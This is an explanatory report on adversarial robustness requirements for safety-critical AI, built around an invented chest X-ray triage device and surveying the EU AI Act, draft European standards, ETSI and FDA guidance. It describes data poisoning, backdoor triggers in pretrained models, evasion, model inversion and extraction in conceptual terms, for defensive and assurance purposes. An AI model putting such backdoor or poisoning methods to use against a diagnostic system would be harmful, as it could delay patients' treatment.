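# Adversarial robustness requirements for safety-critical AI components: threats, verification evidence and assurance

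## What are the threats, and what counts as evidence of resistance?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep giving correct outputs while someone is trying to make it fail. Researchers first studied the problem in spam filters and similar software. It becomes a safety matter when a wrong output can injure someone, as in a car's vision system or a medical device. The AI component then has to resist the attacker. This component is the part of the larger system that consists of the trained model and the code that feeds it inputs and passes on its outputs.

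An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning), craft inputs that a sound model gets wrong (input manipulation), or tamper with something a supplier provides (supply-chain compromise). An attacker can also recover private information about the training data from the model (model inversion) or copy the model (model extraction). A developer has to persuade a regulator or a customer that the component resists all these attacks, but it is not obvious what evidence would show this.

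### From training data to a running device

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. In supervised learning, each example is labelled with the right answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (often millions of numbers) until its outputs mostly match the labels. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, distinguishes this training data from the validation data that developers use to check progress along the way, and from the independent test data on which they measure the finished model. The developer then stores the model as a file and installs it in the component, where users or other machines send it inputs and receive outputs without changing its parameters. Some systems go on learning while in use. NCC Group mostly leave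 those aside, because their developer would have to show that every possible change of behaviour is safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

The example from here on is an invented device that examines chest X-rays and flags suspected collapsed lungs, so that a radiologist reads those images first. Its developer downloaded a public pretrained model, which could already recognise general features of images, and trained it further on labelled X-rays. The developer retrains the model every year on new data from hospitals, and hospital computers query it over the hospital's network.

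The US Food and Drug Administration has a category for products of this kind, software that prioritises urgent images. Under the US rule, which the medical-software consultancy Innolitics reproduces, such a device notifies clinicians but removes no case from the reading queue, and the ordinary standard of care continues alongside it. According to Innolitics's summary of one device for detecting collapsed lungs, at its balanced setting it flagged 93.9% of the X-rays that showed the condition and did not flag 92.2% of the others. Those figures are for ordinary X-rays that no attacker had altered.

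The invented device could be compromised before its developer has done any work, because whoever published the pretrained model may have planted a backdoor in it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Further training does not reliably remove it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites backdoors that survive when a user retrains the last few layers of a model on clean data. Software libraries and purchased datasets carry similar risks.

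In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters records in the hospital data used for training so that the trained model misbehaves, either generally or only on chosen cases. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor. In a well-known 2017 demonstration, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. On an X-ray, the patch might be a faint mark in one corner, and the chosen label might be "no collapsed lung".

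Poisoning is difficult because the attacker needs some control over training, but it has happened outside the laboratory. Attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and someone fed near-identical ransomware samples to the malware service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. In the cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attackers acted after the first release and relied on the operator to keep updating the model. A model retrained yearly can be poisoned the same way, though more slowly.

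In input manipulation, also called evasion, an attacker crafts or alters an input so that a sound model gives a wrong or unsafe output. The attacker needs no access to training. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. In medical imaging, the alteration can be noise too faint for a person to notice, and *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (2022) illustrates how such noise can shift the output of a collapsed-lung detector.

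Model inversion and model extraction both work mainly through queries. This report uses "model inversion" to mean inferring sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs or parameters. This includes membership inference, which is working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership inference alone can be a breach, because if the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Vassilev and colleagues use "model inversion" more narrowly, for attacks that reconstruct a typical member of a class, and treat membership inference separately. Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it.

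### Goals, access and knowledge

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack happens. Its goals come from ordinary computer security. An integrity attack makes the model produce outputs that suit the attacker. An availability attack denies other people a timely and usable service, for example by wrecking the model's overall accuracy. A privacy attack obtains information that the owner meant to restrict. The model itself can be such information, so Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a privacy attack even when no patient's data leaks. For generative systems such as chatbots, they add misuse, which covers attempts to get around the owner's restrictions on output. Misuse has little bearing on a device whose only output is a flag.

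| Threat class | Stage | What the attacker must reach | Usual goal | In the X-ray device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Integrity or availability | Doctored X-rays enter the yearly retraining set |
| Input manipulation | Use | The inputs | Integrity | Someone alters an image on its way from the scanner |
| Model inversion | Use | Queries, or the model file | Privacy | A network user learns that a patient's X-ray was in the training data |
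| Model extraction | Use | Queries | Privacy | A network user trains a copy on the device's answers |
| Supply-chain compromise | Before training, or at any update | A supplier's model, code or data | Any of the three | The public pretrained model contains a backdoor |

These classes overlap. "Supply-chain compromise" describes how an attacker gets in, whereas the other terms describe what the attacker does, so a supplier's poisoned dataset belongs to two classes. The taxonomy also omits attacks that don't exploit anything specific to machine learning. For example, breaking into the developer's server and swapping the model file is an ordinary computer intrusion, though it may harm a patient as much as the attacks the taxonomy covers.

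Attackers' access varies more finely than the table shows. For example, an attacker may be able to submit training images but not control their labels, as is likely for an outsider when a hospital's own radiologists do the labelling. Attacks that work under this restriction, called clean-label attacks, typically need more poisoned records but are more realistic.

A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attack uses only its inputs and outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. For any device on a hospital network, it would be unwise to base tests on the assumption that an intruder has only black-box access.

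Vassilev and colleagues report that black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries to find a successful alteration. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the result against the real target, where it often still works. This is easier than it needs to be with the X-ray device, because anyone can download the pretrained model it was built from. White-box tests assume more knowledge than most attackers will have, so developers use them to see how the component performs in the worst case.

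### From security failure to injury

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its guidance to manufacturers, treats cybersecurity as part of device safety. Attacks can harm patients by delaying diagnosis or treatment, even when they don't involve a machine-learning model. For example, the guidance cites a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients elsewhere.

The X-ray device could cause harm in the same way. If an attacker suppresses the flag on an image that shows a collapsed lung, the image stays in the queue, since the device removes nothing, but no one reads it early, and the patient gets worse in the meantime. An attacker could also cause many false flags, and if the device marks most images as urgent, flagging no longer gets the urgent ones read sooner.

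How much protection a radiologist offers depends on the alteration. Faint noise that misleads only the model leaves the image readable, so the radiologist should still find a collapsed lung, though later than if the model had flagged it. An attacker who changes the visible anatomy may mislead both. In *Staged cyberattack altering mammography images deceives both AI and radiologists*, Murphy reports an experiment in which researchers used a generative model to add or remove signs of cancer. Their diagnostic AI misread 69.1% of the altered images. Five breast radiologists then tried to tell real images from fake ones, with accuracy ranging from 29% to 71%. Spotting a forgery is a different task from making a diagnosis, and five readers are few, but the result gives little reason to rely on a human reader to catch a doctored image.

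Poisoning, manipulated inputs and compromised suppliers can all directly cause a wrong output, whereas inversion and extraction usually affect safety only indirectly. A leaked training record harms a patient's privacy rather than their health, and a copied model does not in itself delay treatment. But extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker with a good copy of the model can prepare manipulated inputs without sending suspicious queries to the hospital. Preventing extraction therefore matters less for safety if the developer has already shown that the device withstands white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model. It matters more if the developer's tests all assumed an attacker without that access, since a stolen copy would undermine those tests.

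### Why an attack is not a random fault

Attacks undermine each step of the reasoning safety engineers have long used for components that fail at random. Engineers estimate how often a part fails, add a spare, and calculate how rarely both will fail together.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of the possible faint alterations to a certain X-ray would make the device stop flagging it. Random noise in the scanner would produce such an alteration about once in a million tries, too rarely for any sensible test programme to notice. Let *f* be the model, *x* the image, *y* the correct answer and *δ* the alteration. Testing with random noise estimates the probability that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, but an attacker who can search needs only one permitted *δ* for which this is true. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate which small changes to the pixels push the output furthest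 in the wrong direction.

Frequencies are also a poor guide to whether anyone will attack. FDA says manufacturers cannot quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling. It tells them to assess exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness. It also recommends that they assume an adversary who controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay the data on it. For the X-ray device, this means assuming the attacker can tamper with every image before it reaches the model.

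A backup model also helps less against attacks than against ordinary errors. Two models from different developers may fail independently on ordinary images, but an input manipulated to fool one model often fools others. Researchers have built single patterns of noise that cause errors on most images and across several model designs. A second model may still be worth having, but the developer cannot present the product of the two failure rates as the chance of a successful attack.

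Tests should cover crude alterations as well as subtle ones. It is reasonable to object that real attackers seldom go to the trouble of a worst-case attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. But this does not show that subtle alterations are safe to ignore, especially in a device that will stay in hospitals for years while attack tools improve.

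### What a developer has to show

A requirement states what the component must do and under what conditions. For resistance to attack, the conditions must include a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they know, what they can reach or change, and what limits their means. An invented example for the X-ray device is that an attacker who knows the model and can change each pixel by no more than a stated amount must not be able to suppress more than 2 in 100 correct flags. "The device shall be robust" is not a useful requirement, because no result could show that the device had failed to meet it.

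Verification means checking whether the component meets the requirement. It produces evidence, such as test results, mathematical proofs, or provenance records showing where data and models came from and what people did to them. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. FDA similarly says that a manufacturer's processes should identify the security risks, set design requirements to control them, and produce evidence that the controls work in the device's environment of use.

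This chain is harder to complete for a trained model than for ordinary software. NCC Group point out that AI applications generally lack a specification of their expected behaviour and make decisions by an opaque process. No document defines what a collapsed lung looks like in every possible X-ray, and an engineer cannot trace a wrong answer to a faulty line of code. The chain therefore has to rely more on testing, although the lack of a specification and the opacity also limit what testing can achieve.

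One successful attack within the stated limits can prove that the device fails an absolute requirement, but a failed attack shows only that this attack, as these testers ran it, did not work. A proof can provide stronger evidence by covering every alteration within a limit, but it does not cover alterations outside that limit. According to Vassilev and colleagues, many defences remain in use because they appear to work in practice, without any guarantee, and stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

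Accuracy on ordinary images measures average performance, so it doesn't show how well a model resists an attacker who searches for the inputs on which it fails. Developers still cannot neglect accuracy, because training a model to resist manipulated inputs usually lowers its accuracy somewhat on clean ones. A hardened X-ray device might therefore miss more collapsed lungs when nobody is attacking it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating such properties together. For a safety-critical component, that means measuring both accuracy and robustness on the version of the model that hospitals will run.

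## What do laws and standards require?

Some laws, technical standards and regulators' guidance call for makers of safety-critical AI components to protect them from attack, but they are not equally binding. A law binds every company it covers. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, so its "shall" applies only to companies that claim to follow it or are required to. A regulator's guidance describes what the regulator expects, but a company may satisfy the law in another way. The most explicit legal duty is in the European Union's AI Act, but that duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

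### The duty in the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its main technical requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit assessment or running critical infrastructure. Others are regulated products or their safety components. The X-ray device would almost certainly count as high-risk if its developer sold it in the EU, because EU law normally requires an outside body to assess diagnostic software.

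Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit their vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. The protection must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". For weaknesses specific to AI, it must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components), adversarial examples (manipulated inputs), confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

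The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine learning researchers do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that robustness research deals with unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not an adversary causes them. Article 15 puts errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, and attacks under cybersecurity. Random scanner noise therefore falls under robustness, while noise that an attacker has optimised falls under cybersecurity. A developer who reports "robustness" results to an assessor should say which of the two the tests covered.

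The split also affects measurement. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not mention cybersecurity by name. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to include the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity, so a hospital should receive some information about resistance to attack. Neither article specifies the units to use.

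These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A provider that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Suppliers have a narrower duty to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the X-ray device's pretrained model came with such a licence, its publisher probably has no such duty to the developer, who then has to investigate the model without help.

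### Dates and exceptions

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including the X-ray device. According to the regulation's preamble, this was because the standards that would tell companies in detail how to comply were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies.

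The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under the European Union's interpretation, once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling more units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A developer that launched the X-ray device in July 2028 could sell it for years without complying with Article 15(5). It is unclear whether yearly retraining would end this exemption, since retraining changes the model's parameters but not necessarily its design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

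The amendments also allow the Commission to limit some requirements, including those in Article 15, for products whose own safety law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. They could cover medical devices, so the developer of the X-ray device does not yet know whether Article 15(5) will apply in full.

A high-risk system that meets the essential cybersecurity requirements of another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, also counts as meeting those of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. But the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so this provision does not apply to the X-ray device.

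### The draft European standard

The AI Act leaves technical detail to standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Companies may show compliance in another way, but they then need to provide more justification.

The standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, a draft by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A public consultation on it ran until 30 July 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft, whose title begins *Artificial intelligence*, gives a publication date of 12 January 2027 and lists the document as not harmonised, so it does not yet carry the presumption of conformity. Publication alone would not change that, because the Commission must also cite the standard.

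The contents page, which the German standards body has published in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows the wording of Article 15(5) closely. For each kind of attack in the Act, there are separate clauses on measures to prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. In the case of data poisoning, the developer of the X-ray device might do the following:

- **Prevent:** accept training images only from hospitals it has checked.
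- **Detect:** screen each new batch for unusual images or labels.
- **Respond:** stop retraining when a batch looks suspicious.
- **Resolve:** remove the bad records and train the model again.
- **Control:** limit the damage from poisoning that nobody noticed, for instance by keeping last year's model ready to reinstall.

These examples are invented. The five-part division is useful because it makes developers plan for what happens if their defences fail. A company that relied only on checking its data would have no measures to list under the last three headings.

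The draft also has a chapter on verification, with separate clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing (with manipulated inputs), confidentiality testing, and exercises in which testers combine several methods as a real attacker might. Within adversarial testing, one clause covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, which matter because the X-ray device might pass a black-box test and fail a white-box one. Another clause covers the events in a system's life that call for testing, and a final one covers acceptance criteria, the results a test must reach for the requirement to count as met.

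CEN-CENELEC count model inversion, membership inference and model extraction as confidentiality attacks, though Article 15(5) does not name these three. CEN-CENELEC leave conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the server that holds the model file, to other standards.

### The ETSI baseline

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a finished European standard that sets minimum security requirements for AI systems in general, whether or not they are safety-critical. Members of ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard refers to the AI Act only for information, and following it creates no presumption of compliance with Article 15.

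The standard divides duties among several roles. For the X-ray device, the manufacturer is the developer and the hospital is the system operator. A hospital that supplies training images is also a data custodian, because it controls the data. Most provisions use "shall" for requirements or "should" for recommendations.

Developers and operators *shall* analyse threats and manage the security risks, including when someone adds or changes a setting. Threat modelling *should* address data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, but this is only a recommendation. A company could therefore conform to the standard with a threat model that left out membership inference, provided it had analysed threats in some form. If a developer finds a threat it cannot resolve, it *shall* tell the operator, and the operator *shall* tell the users.

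Developers *shall* ensure that every model they release has gone through a security assessment that includes tests, and operators *shall* test the system before deployment. Both *should* use independent testers with relevant skills. Developers *should* also check whether the model's outputs would let someone reverse-engineer the model or its training data. This last provision, a recommendation rather than a requirement, is the closest to a test for extraction and inversion.

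Anyone who intends to use a released model *shall* re-run evaluations on it, so the developer of the X-ray device cannot rely on the results published with the pretrained model. But ETSI do not say which evaluations to repeat, and repeating an accuracy test would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the test images.

The provision on updates is weaker. Developers *should* treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. Yearly retraining on new hospital data could reasonably count as a major update, because it gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. Arguably, the retrained model is also a model the developer releases, so the stricter rule on testing applies anyway. A hospital buying the device would do better to settle this in the contract than to rely on that reading.

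The most demanding and least specific provision is that developers and operators *shall* ensure that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. If this is taken literally, no developer of an image classifier could promise it, because researchers keep finding attacks that work. Operators may also consider cost and their "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls. That is a reasonable basis for the choice when the company bears the loss, but a poor one for the X-ray device, where the patient bears it.

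### Medical devices in the United States

US law requires manufacturers of "cyber devices", broadly those that contain software and can connect to the internet, to show that they have dealt with cybersecurity. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) suggests how to do this for devices containing AI. It is not binding, and it uses "should" for recommendations.

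The draft names poisoning, model inversion or stealing, and evasion as threats an attacker could exploit. It also lists data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. The last three can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could cause or worsen them, for example by slowly shifting the input data until the model's accuracy falls.

The minimum testing is much less specific to AI. FDA ask manufacturers to explain how their tests address the risks associated with the model, and to include at least two kinds of test:

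- **Fuzz testing** means feeding software malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or behaves unexpectedly. It might reveal that a corrupted image file stops the X-ray device from working. It would be unlikely to reveal that faint, carefully chosen noise suppresses a flag, because an image with such noise is a perfectly valid file.
- **Penetration testing** means having skilled testers try to break into the system. They could attack the model too, but only if the manufacturer includes this in their brief.

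A manufacturer could carry out both and still have no evidence about evasion, poisoning or inversion. It would then have trouble explaining why its tests were adequate, so the draft does not excuse it from further work. But the draft lets the manufacturer and the reviewer choose the further tests.

The draft is more specific about defences. It suggests protecting against poisoning by authenticating and cleaning data, looking for anomalies, and using cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. It suggests protecting against evasion with strict input checks and adversarial training, which means training the model on manipulated inputs. The FDA also asks manufacturers to explain how they manage the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary inputs.

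The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its fiscal 2026 agenda. It has made the final version a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

FDA reviewers seem to be raising these issues before the draft is final. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about matters such as data poisoning, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm gives no figures and sells advice on such submissions, but it also sees many of them. It mentions a second document behind the questions, CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised report from the medical-technology standards body AAMI. The report describes 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices,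 including compromised software libraries. A manufacturer that ignored the draft because it is not final would probably face delays.

### Aircraft, road vehicles and machinery

Article 15 of the AI Act applies directly to medical devices but not to aircraft or road vehicles. Instead, legislators and regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for the aircraft and road vehicle industries. The 2026 amendments extended this obligation to more parts of aviation law and moved machinery, such as industrial robots, into the same group as aircraft and road vehicles. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

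In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks applicants to identify security risks specific to machine learning that could affect safety, document how they will reduce them, and verify that their controls work. This links threats to evidence more closely than the FDA draft does, because applicants have to test each control against the risk that justified it. However, the concept paper is guidance. In November 2025, EASA began turning its approach into formal specifications with NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment", which opens a consultation and is not binding.

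The main document on AI safety in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800 (2024). It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate model outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. Carmakers handle deliberate attacks mainly under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155, which requires a cybersecurity management system for approval in the countries that apply it.

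Dividing safety from security in this way lets specialists work on what they know, but some attacks fit neither side well. Someone can fool a car's vision system by putting stickers on a road sign, without breaking into the car's electronics, so a security team might leave the problem to the safety team. The safety team might test dirty and damaged signs but not signs altered by someone searching for the pattern most likely to fool the system. A carmaker has to give one of the teams explicit responsibility for such attacks.

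### Coverage of each threat

The table below compares the four texts most relevant to the X-ray device. An entry means that the text addresses the threat, not that it specifies how much resistance is enough.

| Threat class | AI Act, Article 15(5) | prEN 18282 (draft) | EN 304 223 | FDA draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Named | Five kinds of measure; poisoning tests | Developers shall document the origin of public training data; threat models should cover poisoning | Named; suggested controls but no specific test |
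| Input manipulation | Named, as adversarial examples or model evasion | Five kinds of measure; adversarial tests | Systems shall withstand adversarial attacks | Named, as model evasion; suggested controls but no specific test |
| Model inversion | Within "confidentiality attacks" | Five kinds of measure; confidentiality tests | Threat models should cover it; developers should check outputs for it | Named; suggested controls but no specific test |
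| Model extraction | Within "confidentiality attacks" | Five kinds of measure; confidentiality tests | Developers shall protect interfaces they offer to outsiders; they should check outputs for it | Named, as model stealing; watermarking suggested to prove ownership |
| Supply-chain compromise | Named for pretrained components | Five kinds of measure against model poisoning | Users of released models shall re-run evaluations; users of external components shall assess the risks | Pretrained models mentioned under model bias |

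EN 304 223 requires operators to keep logs ("shall") but only recommends ("should") that they analyse them for signs of attack.

### Why the texts set no thresholds

Article 15, EN 304 223 and the cybersecurity section of the FDA draft set no numerical threshold for resistance to attack, such as how large an alteration a model must tolerate, how many poisoned records it must survive or what share of attacks may succeed. The draft prEN 18282 is intended to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for figures that would suit every kind of attack and product.

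There are good reasons for this. A limit on changes to pixels doesn't apply to a system that reads heart rhythms or radar signals. Even among image classifiers, a change that is harmless in a photograph of a road sign could hide the thin line that marks a collapsed lung. CEN-CENELEC add that techniques are still developing and are more mature for some types of system than for others. Their draft therefore lets a provider use other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies the substitution in its technical documentation. A fixed figure could also do harm if it forced developers to give up too much accuracy on ordinary inputs to resist an attack that might never happen.

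Critics on the other side complain that nobody can tell when a system is secure enough. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, achieved through "appropriate" solutions that include particular measures "where appropriate". Two assessors could draw opposite conclusions from the same test results. A careful developer might spend heavily on white-box tests while a competitor ran a few weak attacks, and both could describe their product as resilient. The European Union effectively concedes part of this point, warning in the preamble of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" if standards and guidance do not arrive in time.

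The case for flexibility is a convincing reason for regulators not to set the numbers themselves, but it does not justify leaving out the conditions of the test. A regulator can require a developer to state the attacker's budget and knowledge, and the result that would count as failure, without setting any of them. The FDA already takes this approach to clinical performance. In the same draft that sets only two minimum security tests, it asks manufacturers to fix the success and failure criteria of a performance study in advance and to justify them clinically. The draft's cybersecurity section contains no equivalent request. The developer of the X-ray device would therefore have to decide before testing how many collapsed lungs the device may miss on ordinary images, but could wait until it had seen the results to decide how many the device may miss under attack.

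## How does a threat become a requirement that can be tested?

The law does not set the numbers, so the developer of the X-ray device has to choose them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the routine safety engineers use to turn dangers into requirements. They identify the hazards, judge how likely and severe each one is, choose safeguards, and write testable requirements. For attacks, they also need a threat model and an attacker budget. The budget is the limit a requirement sets on the attacker, such as the size of an input change, the number of poisoned records or the number of queries.

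### From the hazard to the attacker

Hazard analysis begins with the injury and works backwards. The main hazard of the X-ray device is that a patient with a collapsed lung waits too long because no flag appeared in time. Starting there keeps the developer from spending months on attacks that could not hurt anyone, and it can reveal attacks the developer would otherwise miss. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, from the Japan AI Safety Institute, helps with this step by relating twelve methods of attack to their effects on a system. Poisoning or a manipulated image might prevent the flag from appearing, while an "energy-latency" attack, in which someone crafts inputs that make the model run slowly, might delay it.

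The developer then writes a threat model for each cause. For manipulated images, the threat model might describe an intruder on the hospital network who wants to delay treatment, has a copy of the model file, and can alter images on their way from the scanner, but cannot change the device's software.

The developer should then ask whether the model is the right place for the safeguard. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that secretly altering a medical image takes considerably more effort than changing the patient's record. If the scanner signed each image cryptographically and the device checked the signature, an attacker could not alter a signed image unnoticed. That would probably cost less than hardening the model. The model would still need some resistance, because an attacker might take over the scanner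 and tamper with images before it signs them.

### Setting the budget

A budget should be based on the facts of the system rather than on figures customary in research papers. If the largest hospital supplies 3% of the retraining images, 3% is a sensible poisoning budget because it covers an attacker who controls that hospital's data. If the device limits each account to 1,000 queries a day and staff review accounts monthly, an attacker with one account can make about 30,000 queries before a review.

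For manipulated images, the budget is usually a number *ε* that limits how far any pixel may change. The test is trivial if *ε* is too small, but if it is too large, the attacker can erase the thin line that marks a collapsed lung, and "no flag" becomes the right answer for the altered image. One way to choose is to show radiologists increasingly altered images and set *ε* to the largest value at which they still reliably see the collapse.

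### Why 3,000 clean trials are not enough

Suppose the developer adds random noise within the budget to 3,000 X-rays and the device gets every one right. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. (A handy approximation for any number of clean trials *n* is 3/*n*.)

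That is a good result for scanner noise. But the calculation assumes that inputs in use come from the same source as those in the test, and an attacker does not draw inputs at random. If one in a million permitted alterations suppressed the flag, 3,000 random trials would miss all of them 99.7% of the time, whereas an attacker who searched could well find one in fewer than 3,000 queries.

Statistics can still help if the developer samples X-rays at random but searches for the alterations. For each sampled image *x* with correct answer *y*, testers look for the most damaging alteration *δ* within the budget and record whether it makes the model's answer wrong (*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*). They then calculate the share of sampled images for which it does.

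Even this figure has limits, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The figure is an average over images rather than a worst-case guarantee, so an attacker who can choose which patient's image to alter will do better than the average. The search is also approximate, so a stronger one might succeed on more images.

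### The finished requirement

"The device shall be robust to adversarial attack" could now become:

> An attacker must not be able to suppress more than 2 in 100 of the flags that release 5 correctly raises on adult chest X-rays from supported scanners. This limit applies to an attacker who has the model file, knows its defences, and can change each pixel by up to 1% of the brightness range. The release passes if testers using the agreed attacks suppress no more than 4 flags in a random sample of 500.

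The numbers are invented but statistically related. If the attacks suppressed 2% of flags, a sample of 500 would show 4 or fewer suppressions only about 3% of the time. A pass therefore gives more than 95% confidence that the true share is below 2% for those attacks and that kind of image.

A device that flagged every X-ray would meet this requirement, because no alteration would suppress a flag. The developer therefore also needs to hold the same release to a minimum accuracy on unaltered images and a limit on how many false flags an attacker can cause.

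The figure of 2 in 100 should come from clinicians, who can judge how many delayed readings a hospital could tolerate during an attack. It may be unattainable. The National Academies report that models had not got much beyond 70% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for resistance to manipulated images. The benchmark's images are not X-rays, so the 70% figure does not carry over directly, but it suggests that 98% would be ambitious. A developer whose device fails the test can add safeguards elsewhere or narrow the device's intended use, but relaxing the criterion after seeing the result would defeat its purpose.

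The requirement should also state when a pass lapses:

- **The model or its code changes.** This includes yearly retraining and any change to the score at which the device raises a flag.
- **The images change.** *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the example of a hospital upgrading its X-ray machine. The mix of patients matters too, because a system trained at a university hospital may make more errors on, say, a rural population.
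- **The attacker improves.** Someone may publish an attack that beats the ones the testers used, or gain access that the threat model ruled out.

The table gives a one-line requirement for each class of threat, again with invented figures.

| Threat class | Requirement for the X-ray device |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker who controls 3% of the retraining images, but not their labels, must not be able to plant a trigger that suppresses more than 2 in 100 correct flags. |
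| Input manipulation | An attacker with the model file who changes each pixel by up to 1% must not be able to suppress more than 2 in 100 correct flags. |
| Model inversion | An attacker with 30,000 queries must not be able to identify more than 2 in 1,000 training patients while wrongly naming 1 in 1,000 other patients. |
| Model extraction | An attacker with 30,000 queries must not be able to build a copy that agrees with the device more than 2 percentage points more often than a model trained only on public X-rays. |
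| Supply-chain compromise | Acceptance checks must reject every file that differs from the one the supplier signed, and at least 95 of 100 pretrained models in which testers have planted backdoors of listed types. |

The extraction requirement includes a comparison because any two accurate models agree on most X-rays, so high agreement alone would not show that someone had copied the model.

### Are tiny pixel changes a realistic threat?

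Gilmer and colleagues argued that most research on defences studied a scenario with little connection to security, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product where an attacker would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, since their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

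They also objected to how researchers measure small changes. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it counts as a large change under the usual measures. A model could therefore pass a test with a small *ε* and still fail on an image shifted by one pixel.

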